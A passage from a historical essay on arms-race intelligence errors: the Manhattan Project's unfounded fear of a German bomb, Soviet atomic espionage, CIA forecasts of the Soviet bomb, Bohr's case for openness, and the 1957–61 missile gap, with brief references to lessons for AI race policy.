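Fear of Germany had started the project, but by 1944 it was no longer the only reason to continue. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of that year. Popp and colleagues think that stopping was not a real option because of the project's cost and momentum, and the war against Japan was still going on.

Officials had also begun to consider Japan as a target well before Alsos reported. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had in mind using the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. Japan had no atomic bomb to deter, so a weapon that the scientists had justified as a defence against Hitler was becoming one that the United States would use first.

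Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave once it was clear that there was no German bomb, though his colleagues had much the same information. He later said the whole purpose of his being there had ceased to exist, but Wellerstein notes that other factors may have contributed.

### A mistaken sprint?

Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, uses this history as a warning about AI. He and Christian Ruhl set out the argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Scientists pushed for the Manhattan Project because they feared a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Germany was not building one, so the project was not needed to deter Hitler, and it did not deter him. Its main effects were that nuclear weapons arrived sooner and Soviet spies had something to steal. It also took 0.4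 per cent of American GDP in 1944, which could have gone to other war production. Belfield's second example is the missile gap of the late 1950s. He concludes that scientists should make very sure a rival is running a crash programme before they support one themselves.

Belfield and Ruhl attribute the German decision to Hitler, in June 1942, while Popp and colleagues trace it to Army Ordnance and Speer, but the difference matters little to the argument. A more serious objection is that the argument relies on hindsight. In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and Hitler having the only one would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it might have justified the cost. Critics also point out that two mistaken races cannot show that such mistakes are common, particularly since American officials later underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

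Belfield concedes much of this. He and Ruhl say the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew, and he presents his cases as cautionary tales rather than a count. He and his critics mostly agree about the original decision but differ over how much weight to give the mistake.

Einstein regretted what came of the letter but still thought he had had a reason to sign it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build the bomb. In 1952 he wrote in a Japanese magazine that he "did not see any other way out", as National Geographic (2017) reports. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, but added that the German danger gave "some justification", according to Madan.

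The belief that Germany might be building a bomb was reasonable until at least 1942. Preston (2017) blames the Allies' error on fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case. Both played a part, but the Allies also had good evidence in the published physics and Germany's scientific strength. Compton's warning that the danger was even more imminent than people had supposed is harder to defend, because he had learned nothing about German bombs, only about American ones. It looks like threat inflation, even if he was sincere. By early 1944 the evidence clearly suggested that Germany was not building a bomb, and Groves could justify his position only by the consequences of being wrong.

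Better intelligence might not have stopped the project, even in 1942. A full account of the German army's decision would have shown Washington that Germany was not building a bomb that summer, but the German government could have reversed that decision. On Compton's timetable, a bomb took about two years, so a German programme started that autumn could have produced one by the end of 1944. Regular reports on Germany's uranium and heavy water would have been more useful, because a shortage of materials takes longer to reverse than a policy. With those reports, Roosevelt might have chosen a smaller programme that he could expand if they became more alarming.

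That choice would have become harder every month. The Americans began building the factories at Oak Ridge in February 1943, and the British did not reach their conclusion until the end of that year. I think this is the best reason to accept Belfield's advice about finding out early. It also weakens his claim that the false belief about Germany caused everything that followed, since the Americans carried on after they stopped believing it.

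The German side is less favourable to openness. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, says that much of the project's secrecy was meant mainly to keep the Germans from learning of it, though he found almost nothing published on how much they knew. German officials had given up on a bomb partly because they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Time reported that Goudsmit later told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away" and had believed the Allies were even further from success than they themselves were. If Roosevelt had revealed the American programme in 1942, Speer would have had a strong reason to reconsider. Allied secrecy probably helped to keep Germany out of the race, even though German secrecy had helped to drive the Allies on.

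## How the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project

Allied secrecy worked much better against Germany than against the Soviet Union, where one physicist guessed at the American project from the secrecy itself. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a fission specialist serving in the Soviet air force, searched Western physics journals for recent work on splitting uranium nuclei and found none. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he concluded that the Americans must have a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

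American physicists themselves arranged to keep fission research out of the journals. From 1940, a committee under Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to hold back fission papers so that German scientists would not learn from them. This hid the results, but anyone who had followed the subject could see that the papers had stopped.

Flyorov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it now looks. German journals published nuclear physics throughout the war, even while the German army paid for uranium research, although Linda Hall Library, which calls his reasoning "almost Holmesian", says that German papers on fission had disappeared too. Silence can also have an ordinary explanation. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later claimed that the lack of any American response to their paper helped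 convince his colleagues that America was building a bomb. But the Americans hardly had a bomb project to hide in 1940. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the Soviet Union had just signed a pact with Hitler, which was reason enough not to reply.

Stalin signed an order for a small research project on 28 September 1942, five months after Flyorov's letter, and by then he had other information. Linda Hall Library's statement that he "promptly" did what Flyorov asked is therefore inaccurate. Soviet officials had received such proposals before. Maslov (1941), a physicist from Kharkov, had urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based on research papers, most of them foreign. But in 1941 officials had no sign that another government thought a bomb worth funding.

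### What the spies passed on

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists finished the MAUD report, which said that an atomic bomb would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and could be ready within a few years. A copy reached Moscow in October, almost certainly through John Cairncross, a British civil servant. Other spies later sent material from the American project.

| Spy | Position | Main information | When |
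|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Secretary to a British minister | The MAUD report | 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British project, later at Los Alamos | Isotope separation, then the properties of plutonium and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | From 1941; the bomb in 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos, 19 years old | Implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb | From late 1944 |
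| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts for the explosive lenses | 1945 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Montreal | Reactor research and tiny uranium samples | 1945 |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Production of plutonium and polonium | 1944 to 1946 |

Fuchs gave the most information, over the longest period. A Soviet file cited in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first delivery to September 1941. He and Hall did not know about each other, so Moscow could compare two separate accounts of the same weapon. Koval's contribution is the hardest to judge. Russia did not publicly honour him until 2007, when officials credited him with the recipe for the polonium device that starts the chain reaction. Those officials were awarding him a medal, so they are not the best judges of what his work was worth.

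In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains why Soviet leaders did not act on the MAUD report for almost a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a bomb that might exist in three years was not much use. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good to be true. Stalin signed the September order only after information about German uranium research arrived by a different route.

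Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet bomb project, first saw the British report late in 1942. He judged it the work of very good physicists and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. But he could not tell most of them why he had changed his mind. He kept the stolen papers in his desk and used them to direct the research. His staff admired what they took to be his intuition, and some assumed that another Soviet team was working on the same problems.

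Spying saved the Soviet Union time, but because the Soviets feared disinformation, they spent some of that time checking what they received. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, and his colleagues checked everything in it for themselves. Beria did not trust his own scientists either. When Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running.

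A genuine report misled Soviet scientists more than any planted one did. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and one Soviet group worked from them. A second group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, checked the first group's calculations without seeing the reports and concluded that the design would not work. Fuchs had accurately reported a design that the Americans themselves mistakenly believed in.

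### What the information was worth

The spies told Moscow that a bomb was possible and that others were building one, and they saved Soviet physicists some of the design work.

Until August 1945, evidence that an atomic bomb could be built was scarce. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits the secret reports with overturning the Soviet assumption that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. After Hiroshima, it was public knowledge that the bomb worked. The spies' warning therefore gave Stalin a head start of about three years, which he used to run a small laboratory.

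The design information stayed useful for longer. Soviet scientists knew that plutonium should work in a bomb but had none to test. Fuchs told them that plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for the simplest design, which fires one piece of metal into another, to work. Los Alamos had discovered this in 1944 and had to reorganise around implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly.

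Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union lie between six months and two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flyorov said in old age that it was "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). An article by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's estimate as months or even years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years, the top of most other estimates, a conservative figure.

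Some of these witnesses had a stake in how much credit the spies received. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was responsible for the Soviet bomb. This made the scientists so angry that they published the secret record to show how much they had solved themselves, though they admitted that the spies had kept them from pursuing approaches that wouldn't have worked.

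The best argument for a low estimate of the time Fuchs's help saved is that getting uranium and plutonium delayed the Soviet project more than bomb design did. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough ore. Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town at the end of the war, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first reactor. The first plutonium-producing reactor started only in June 1948, and faults then shut it down for a long time. A bomb design finished early could not have been used until there was plutonium for it, so Fuchs's help shortened the programme only if the designers would otherwise have finished after the reactor engineers.

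Without his warning about plutonium, they might have done so. They could not have found the problem themselves until they had made some plutonium, which would have been after December 1946 at the earliest. They would still have had more than two years to work out implosion, which took Los Alamos about one year with many more people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built nuclear weapons within a few years without spying.

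The hydrogen bomb offers a rough check on how much the Soviet Union depended on espionage, since Fuchs's information on it was mostly misleading. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage design in November 1955. The three-year gap was shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. The Soviet physicists clearly did not depend on stolen designs, although the comparison favors them because by then they had reactors and trained staff.

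### The crash programme of August 1945

Stalin knew about the American project for nearly three years before he gave the Soviet one much priority. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* describes a letter of 29 September 1944 in which Kurchatov complained to Beria and pleaded for more support. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed perhaps 1,000 people early in 1945, about as many as the German one. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400. Agents then reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT, but Stalin still did not order a crash programme.

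On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the Hiroshima bomb, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee for the atomic project and an organisation to build its factories. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare expense, although the country had lost about 27 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the project, most in mining, prospecting and construction.

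Three Soviet officials who were at the Potsdam conference in July later recalled that Stalin wanted to speed up work on the bomb as soon as President Truman hinted at a new weapon. That would put his decision almost four weeks earlier, but the spies' reports, which had been arriving since 1941, would still not be the cause.

Stalin learned from Hiroshima, and not from his agents, that the bomb was more destructive than they had forecast and that the Americans were willing to drop it on a city. The bombing also made the weapon's existence public. Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect a war soon but feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the peace. It could hardly have done so while the bomb was officially secret.

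The bombing of Hiroshima best explains the size of the Soviet programme. The secret reports help explain why it could start so quickly, because Kurchatov already had a team and a design to copy.

### American forecasts

While Soviet agents were reading about American bomb design, American analysts struggled to find out whether the Soviet Union had a working reactor. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946, the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted that it could come before 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

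The analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a large programme. The Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, and Britain and America had bought up most of the known supplies elsewhere. But by then the Soviet Union was mining poorer ore in places the surveys had missed, and a huge workforce in Eastern Europe was mining more.

In early 1947 an informant told the CIA that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Factories could use calcium this pure to make uranium metal, and the CIA's analysts knew of no other use for so much of it. They calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, and suggested that the uranium was for two large plutonium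 reactors. But they decided that the Soviet ore supply, as they had estimated it, could not support such reactors, and they kept that estimate.

In the same June 1947 report, the analysts estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb "in the worst case", if its progress matched the American pace from then on. They arrived at January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four months before that date. A worst-case estimate prepares a government only for the possibilities its analysts include, and these analysts had ruled out the possibility that the Soviet Union could get enough uranium by then.

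They had also assumed that Soviet scientists would need to solve every problem as slowly as the Americans had. Steury notes that this ignored the help the Soviets could get from German scientists, published American information, espionage and knowing that a bomb would work. In July 1950, when Fuchs had been in a British prison for months, the CIA's analysts still thought that the Soviet programme had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

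One accurate report probably made the CIA's estimate worse. The 1948 text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* says that by mid-1947 top Soviet leaders were very worried about the slow pace of the work. This fits the Soviet record, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the programme could be two years behind his timetable and still far ahead of the CIA's.

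According to the National Security Archive, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that he did not think the agency had been surprised, since it was wrong by only a "few months". That is fair for the earliest date, but the error was nearly four years for the most probable date.

### The first argument about openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project, thought secrecy towards the Soviet Union would start an arms race. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, but not to explain how to make it. They could then discuss international control while nobody yet had a weapon to give up.

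In May 1944, Niels Bohr failed to persuade Churchill that the Soviet Union should be told about the project. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August. But when the two leaders met at Hyde Park in September, they rejected Bohr's proposal, agreed to keep the project in the "utmost secrecy" and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking to the Russians. Churchill wrote privately that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, had started work at Los Alamos in August.

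In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made a similar argument to the US government. The Franck Report said that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would keep other countries from building a bomb for more than a few years. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. But if there was little hope of agreement, the report said, even a demonstration might be a mistake and there was a case for secrecy, because rivals would start racing to build their own bombs as soon as they saw it.

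A panel of leading physicists said they could think of no demonstration of the bomb likely to end the war. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, eventually recommended that he tell Stalin about it. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it atomic or suggest talks.

Less than three weeks later, on 12 August, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official technical history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Nagasaki had been bombed three days earlier. Wellerstein (2016), in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report*, calls it one of the more improbable products of the war. General Groves wanted to inform the public and show his staff the limits on what they could disclose. Broadly, Smyth could include information that other scientists knew or could easily work out, and information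 that would not help anyone produce bombs. He described the physics and the main ways of making uranium-235 and plutonium but left out implosion.

The report still helped Soviet scientists choose between methods, because they could see from it which ones had worked. Kurchatov's staff could also read it openly, while he kept the spies' papers in his desk. The Americans had now told their rival how they made bomb material but had not begun to discuss what either country should do about it.

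The strongest argument for Bohr's proposal is that it carried little risk. Stalin already knew about the bomb, so telling him would have revealed almost nothing, whereas silence showed him that his allies were hiding it. His own project was still small, and neither side had built an arsenal. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the related point that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks about the bomb until June 1946, when the Soviet crash programme was already ten months old, so early openness was never tried and can't be said to have failed.

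Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb whatever Roosevelt told him. Holloway began his research agreeing with Bohr but ended it unconvinced. He suspects that Stalin would have taken a friendly disclosure as a threat, since it meant "we have something you don't have". When the United States proposed international control in 1946, Stalin saw it as a way to keep the American monopoly. Any treaty would also have needed inspectors at nuclear sites run by the Soviet secret police.

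The sceptics' best evidence comes from the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, and Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950 Truman announced publicly that the United States would build it. Beria at once asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month. By contrast, Soviet leaders did not find out how powerful the American test of November 1952 had been, and Holloway found no sign that the test hurried them.

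Unlike the disclosure Bohr had in mind, Truman's announcement came with no offer to negotiate, and Truman made it partly because the Soviet test of 1949 had alarmed the US government. There is good evidence that news of a rival's programme can speed up a race, but much less on whether the same news would do so as part of a proposal for joint control.

Early openness would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb, though it might have made relations less hostile afterwards. Holloway still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam what the weapon was and that the two countries needed to talk about it. Telling him would not have improved the American forecasts, however, unless Stalin had disclosed something about his uranium in return.

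## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American analysts had expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. In the late 1950s they made the opposite mistake and forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. People called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association points out that the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in service than the United States did in those years.

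Before the missile gap, a 1955 forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960 led officials to fear a "bomber gap". In 1960, the intelligence agencies expected the total to be about 135 by midyear, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). Kyle Balzer argues in The Strategy Bridge that this mistake might have taught analysts to doubt how fast Soviet factories could produce missiles.

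American intelligence agencies had a shock in 1957. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) describes American intelligence as having missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough of the time. This is a little harsh, since an American U-2 spy plane had photographed the test range three weeks before the August announcement, but the agencies did not want to be late again.

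### The forecasts

In December 1957 the CIA, the State Department and the armed services' intelligence branches produced a joint estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have its first 10 ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

The estimators had no direct evidence of launch sites or of preparations for mass production. They chose the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily and then worked out whether the Soviet economy could manage it. They judged that the Soviet Union could afford the programme, which would need a peak output of about 40 missiles a month, 50 launch sites, about 28,000 crew and initial spending of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion. By then only four rockets had flown from the new test range, two of them carrying satellites, and the Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted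 that ICBM flight tests had begun.

The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The later counts come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Forecast | Later count of launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint | 100 missiles between mid-1959 and mid-1960 | 4 in mid-1960 |
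| December 1957 | Joint | 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 38 in mid-1962 |
| November 1958 | Joint | 500 missiles, probably in 1962 | 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Joint | 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 | 4 on both dates |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 launchers in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | 400 launchers in mid-1963 | 91 |
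| August 1960 | Air Force | 700 launchers in mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 200 launchers in mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Joint | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Joint | 10–25 launchers at the time | 4 in mid-1961 |

Some well-known figures do not quite match these documents. Thielmann writes that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500. In the December 1957 estimate, both numbers appear in a single forecast, which the Air Force approved, and 1960 is the earliest date given for 500. Balzer cites a 1957 forecast of 1,000 by mid-1961, twice the highest number in the December estimate.

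Thielmann also says that by early 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 36 missiles by the end of that year. The nearest figure in the February 1960 estimate is 35, but that figure is for the middle of the year. Thielmann counts two Soviet missiles deployed by the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers. They may be counting different things, but the force was tiny by either count.

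The forecasts also fell by less than the table suggests, because the early ones count missiles and the later ones count launchers. The 1957 planners assumed two missiles for each launcher, so their 500 missiles meant 250 launchers. In February 1960 most agencies still expected 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1962. After more than two years of evidence, they expected the force to arrive later but to be hardly any smaller.

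### Where the error came from

Soviet secrecy left analysts with very little evidence. The government barred foreigners from most of the country, and Western agencies had no well-placed spies in the missile programme for most of the 1950s, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The best evidence came from the test range, where American instruments could detect launches.

The tests suggested a slow programme. CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) says that in May 1958 the agencies moved the probable date of the first operational missiles six months later because there had been fewer firings than they expected. In November they kept the new date even though firings were still scarce. A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but when it met again that August, it found there had been only 15. It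 concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort.

The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of the SS-6, the American name for the missile they were testing. Parkinson and Potter call this ignorance the major flaw in the February 1960 estimate. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous launch complex, and burned a super-cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The Soviet Union was developing better missiles to replace it. The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would widely deploy a missile it was still testing. But the same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft, so the tests were weaker evidence of planned deployment than they seemed.

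To fill the gaps, analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases and other targets. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian), an advance copy of the February 1960 conclusions, puts the number at 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 for a very good chance of severely damaging the bases. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, so they forecast fewer. But their forecast still depended partly on their own calculation of what Soviet planners would aim for. When they repeated the calculation in summer 1960, they found the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

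They also gave too little weight to what they failed to find. In April 1960 an interagency group finished examining about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts consulted American missile contractors and worked out that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers. U-2 flights had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, which could explain the missing launch sites, but the lack of any sign of so many workers was much harder to explain.

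The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. But in the next estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Bird and Bird say that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit. But self-interest better explains why the error persisted than how it began. The Army and Navy had accepted the figure of 500 in 1957, and the Air Force's February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 fell within the other agencies' range. The Air Force disagreed mainly about later years, because its intelligence chief thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and not just enough missiles to deter an attack. In August 1960,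 after the search failed to confirm any operational site, the Air Force raised its mid-1963 forecast from 640 launchers to 700.

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they also had a reason to prefer a low estimate. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget, probably at their expense. Parkinson and Potter think that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services.

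### Gates changes the yardstick

Until January 1960, the government gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build. The December 1957 estimate stated only that the missiles "could probably be produced" on its timetable. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future".

His successor, Thomas Gates, appeared before the House Appropriations Committee on 13 January 1960 (*Department of Defense Appropriations, 1961*, 1960). Thielmann quotes him as saying that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", while the new ones described what the Soviet Union would probably do. At another hearing that month, Gates said that on this basis there was no missile gap.

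A probable figure was more useful for comparison with American plans, but the timing made senators suspicious. Critics accused the administration of neglecting missiles, and in an election year it was announcing that it had changed how it measured the threat. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January by promising to find out "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told him repeatedly that the lower forecast also reflected new evidence. Dulles was right, since the slow pace of testing had already persuaded the expert panel. But when a senator asked about Soviet test failures, Dulles answered that the sources were highly sensitive, and this secrecy made the CIA's reassurance harder to believe.

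Gates's change also corrected less of the error than he suggested. The February 1960 estimate was supposed to give the probable Soviet force, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed that estimates give both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Readers could then have seen how much of an alarming estimate was due to caution.

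### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of what the Americans could not see. After Sputnik he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts assessing such claims accepted this one as fact.

Soviet missile claims had some credibility. In 1957 US intelligence agencies had noted that such announcements were generally based on real achievements. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik's signal, so the world knew that the Soviet Union could build a large rocket. Khrushchev next made a claim about how many it was building, which outsiders could not check.

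When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the fact that "Americans believed in our power". They did, but their belief did not get him what he wanted in Berlin. In the winter of 1958–59 he gave the West six months to agree to a German peace treaty on his terms. NATO held together, and his campaign faded in the first half of 1959, just as American analysts were accepting his missile claims.

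In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM programme was practically nonexistent. Satellite photographs supported him that summer. In September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still predicted a faster build-up than the others did. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop published the gist of the new estimate, so Khrushchev could read in an American newspaper that his bluff had failed.

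### Alarm and election politics

Washington was alarmed before it had any detailed forecasts. President Eisenhower had asked a committee for a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians from a Soviet attack. Its secret findings, known as the Gaither Report, are dated 7 November 1957, a month before the agencies approved their forecast figures of 100 and 500. A newspaper soon described the report under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

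Eisenhower's opponents used the fear against him. After Sputnik, Senator Stuart Symington, a possible Democratic candidate for president, called for a special session of Congress, according to American Heritage. Senator John F. Kennedy blamed "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for an American defeat in the missile race, according to JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Some press figures were higher than even the Air Force's February 1960 forecast of 800 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* mentions an expected 500 to 1,500 in 1962–63.

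Kennedy knew something of the official estimates before he became president. Day rejects the common story that officials withheld them until then, and Thielmann cites research suggesting that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from the administration. But he did not invent the threat. When he predicted on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would lead in missiles in the early 1960s, the CIA director's forecast was also far too high.

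### How much did the false estimate cause?

Bird and Bird report that Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. By the mid-1960s the United States had about 1,000 ICBMs. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl argue that the mistaken fear of a missile gap caused an unnecessary rush to build weapons, which hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

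Fear of a missile gap probably did speed up the American missile program. But the first American ICBM, the Atlas D, was ready in September 1959, less than two years after the Gaither Report, so most of its development must have begun before the scare. The United States also built most of its force after the gap had disappeared. Belfield and Ruhl cite the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who put the 1961 balance at about forty American missiles to four Soviet ones. They say the four came from that year's intelligence estimate, but the declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25. A later estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, forecast 250 to 350 Soviet launchers in mid-1965. The United States was building roughly three times as many missiles as it expected the Soviet Union to have.

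Other reasons to build missiles remained after the estimate proved false. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness and would have found it awkward to cancel missiles once in office. The Air Force still wanted them. There were also sound military reasons, since missiles in hardened silos were more likely to survive an attack than bombers on a runway, and Penkovsky had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many ICBMs.

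Wohlstetter argues that American strategic budgets fell almost exponentially from a plateau in 1956–1961. If so, the number of missiles rose while total strategic spending fell, and part of the increase was a shift from one type of weapon to another. The false estimate probably did more to speed up the first missiles and win political support for them than to set the final number at 1,000. Even so, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, spoke of "a myth in the country that did great harm" in a secretly recorded conversation with the president.

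The Soviet force grew too, from 38 launchers in mid-1962 to 91 a year later. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians often cite the shortage of ICBMs as one reason. Balzer writes that the Soviet long-range missile force was larger than the American one by the early 1970s.

McNamara saw such growth as part of an action-reaction cycle between the two powers. Balzer sides with James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, who called that model "half-baked". He quotes a Soviet war planner who said that his government had sought superiority, and he notes that the Soviet build-up accelerated as American numbers levelled off. That timing does not rule out a reaction, because a large missile force takes years to build. Balzer also says that in the early 1960s the Kremlin considered 200 ICBMs a workable deterrent. It later built many more, and an obvious possible reason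 is that it then faced 1,000 American missiles.

Khrushchev's secrecy let him bluff, but the bluff helped to justify the American missiles that left him further behind. If he had published his real numbers in 1959, he would have weakened the case for more American missiles, but he would also have faced the risk of an American first strike sooner. When American officials finally saw how small the Soviet force was, Balzer reports, they were "highly confident" that they could destroy it in a first strike.

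American missile programmes were much less secret. In 1960 the agencies assumed that Soviet planners could estimate them fairly accurately from public sources. Even so, the Soviet Union did not rush to build ICBMs, at least while the American force was still small. It kept its first ICBM force very small and waited for a better missile.

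## Deliberate ambiguity in Israel and Iraq

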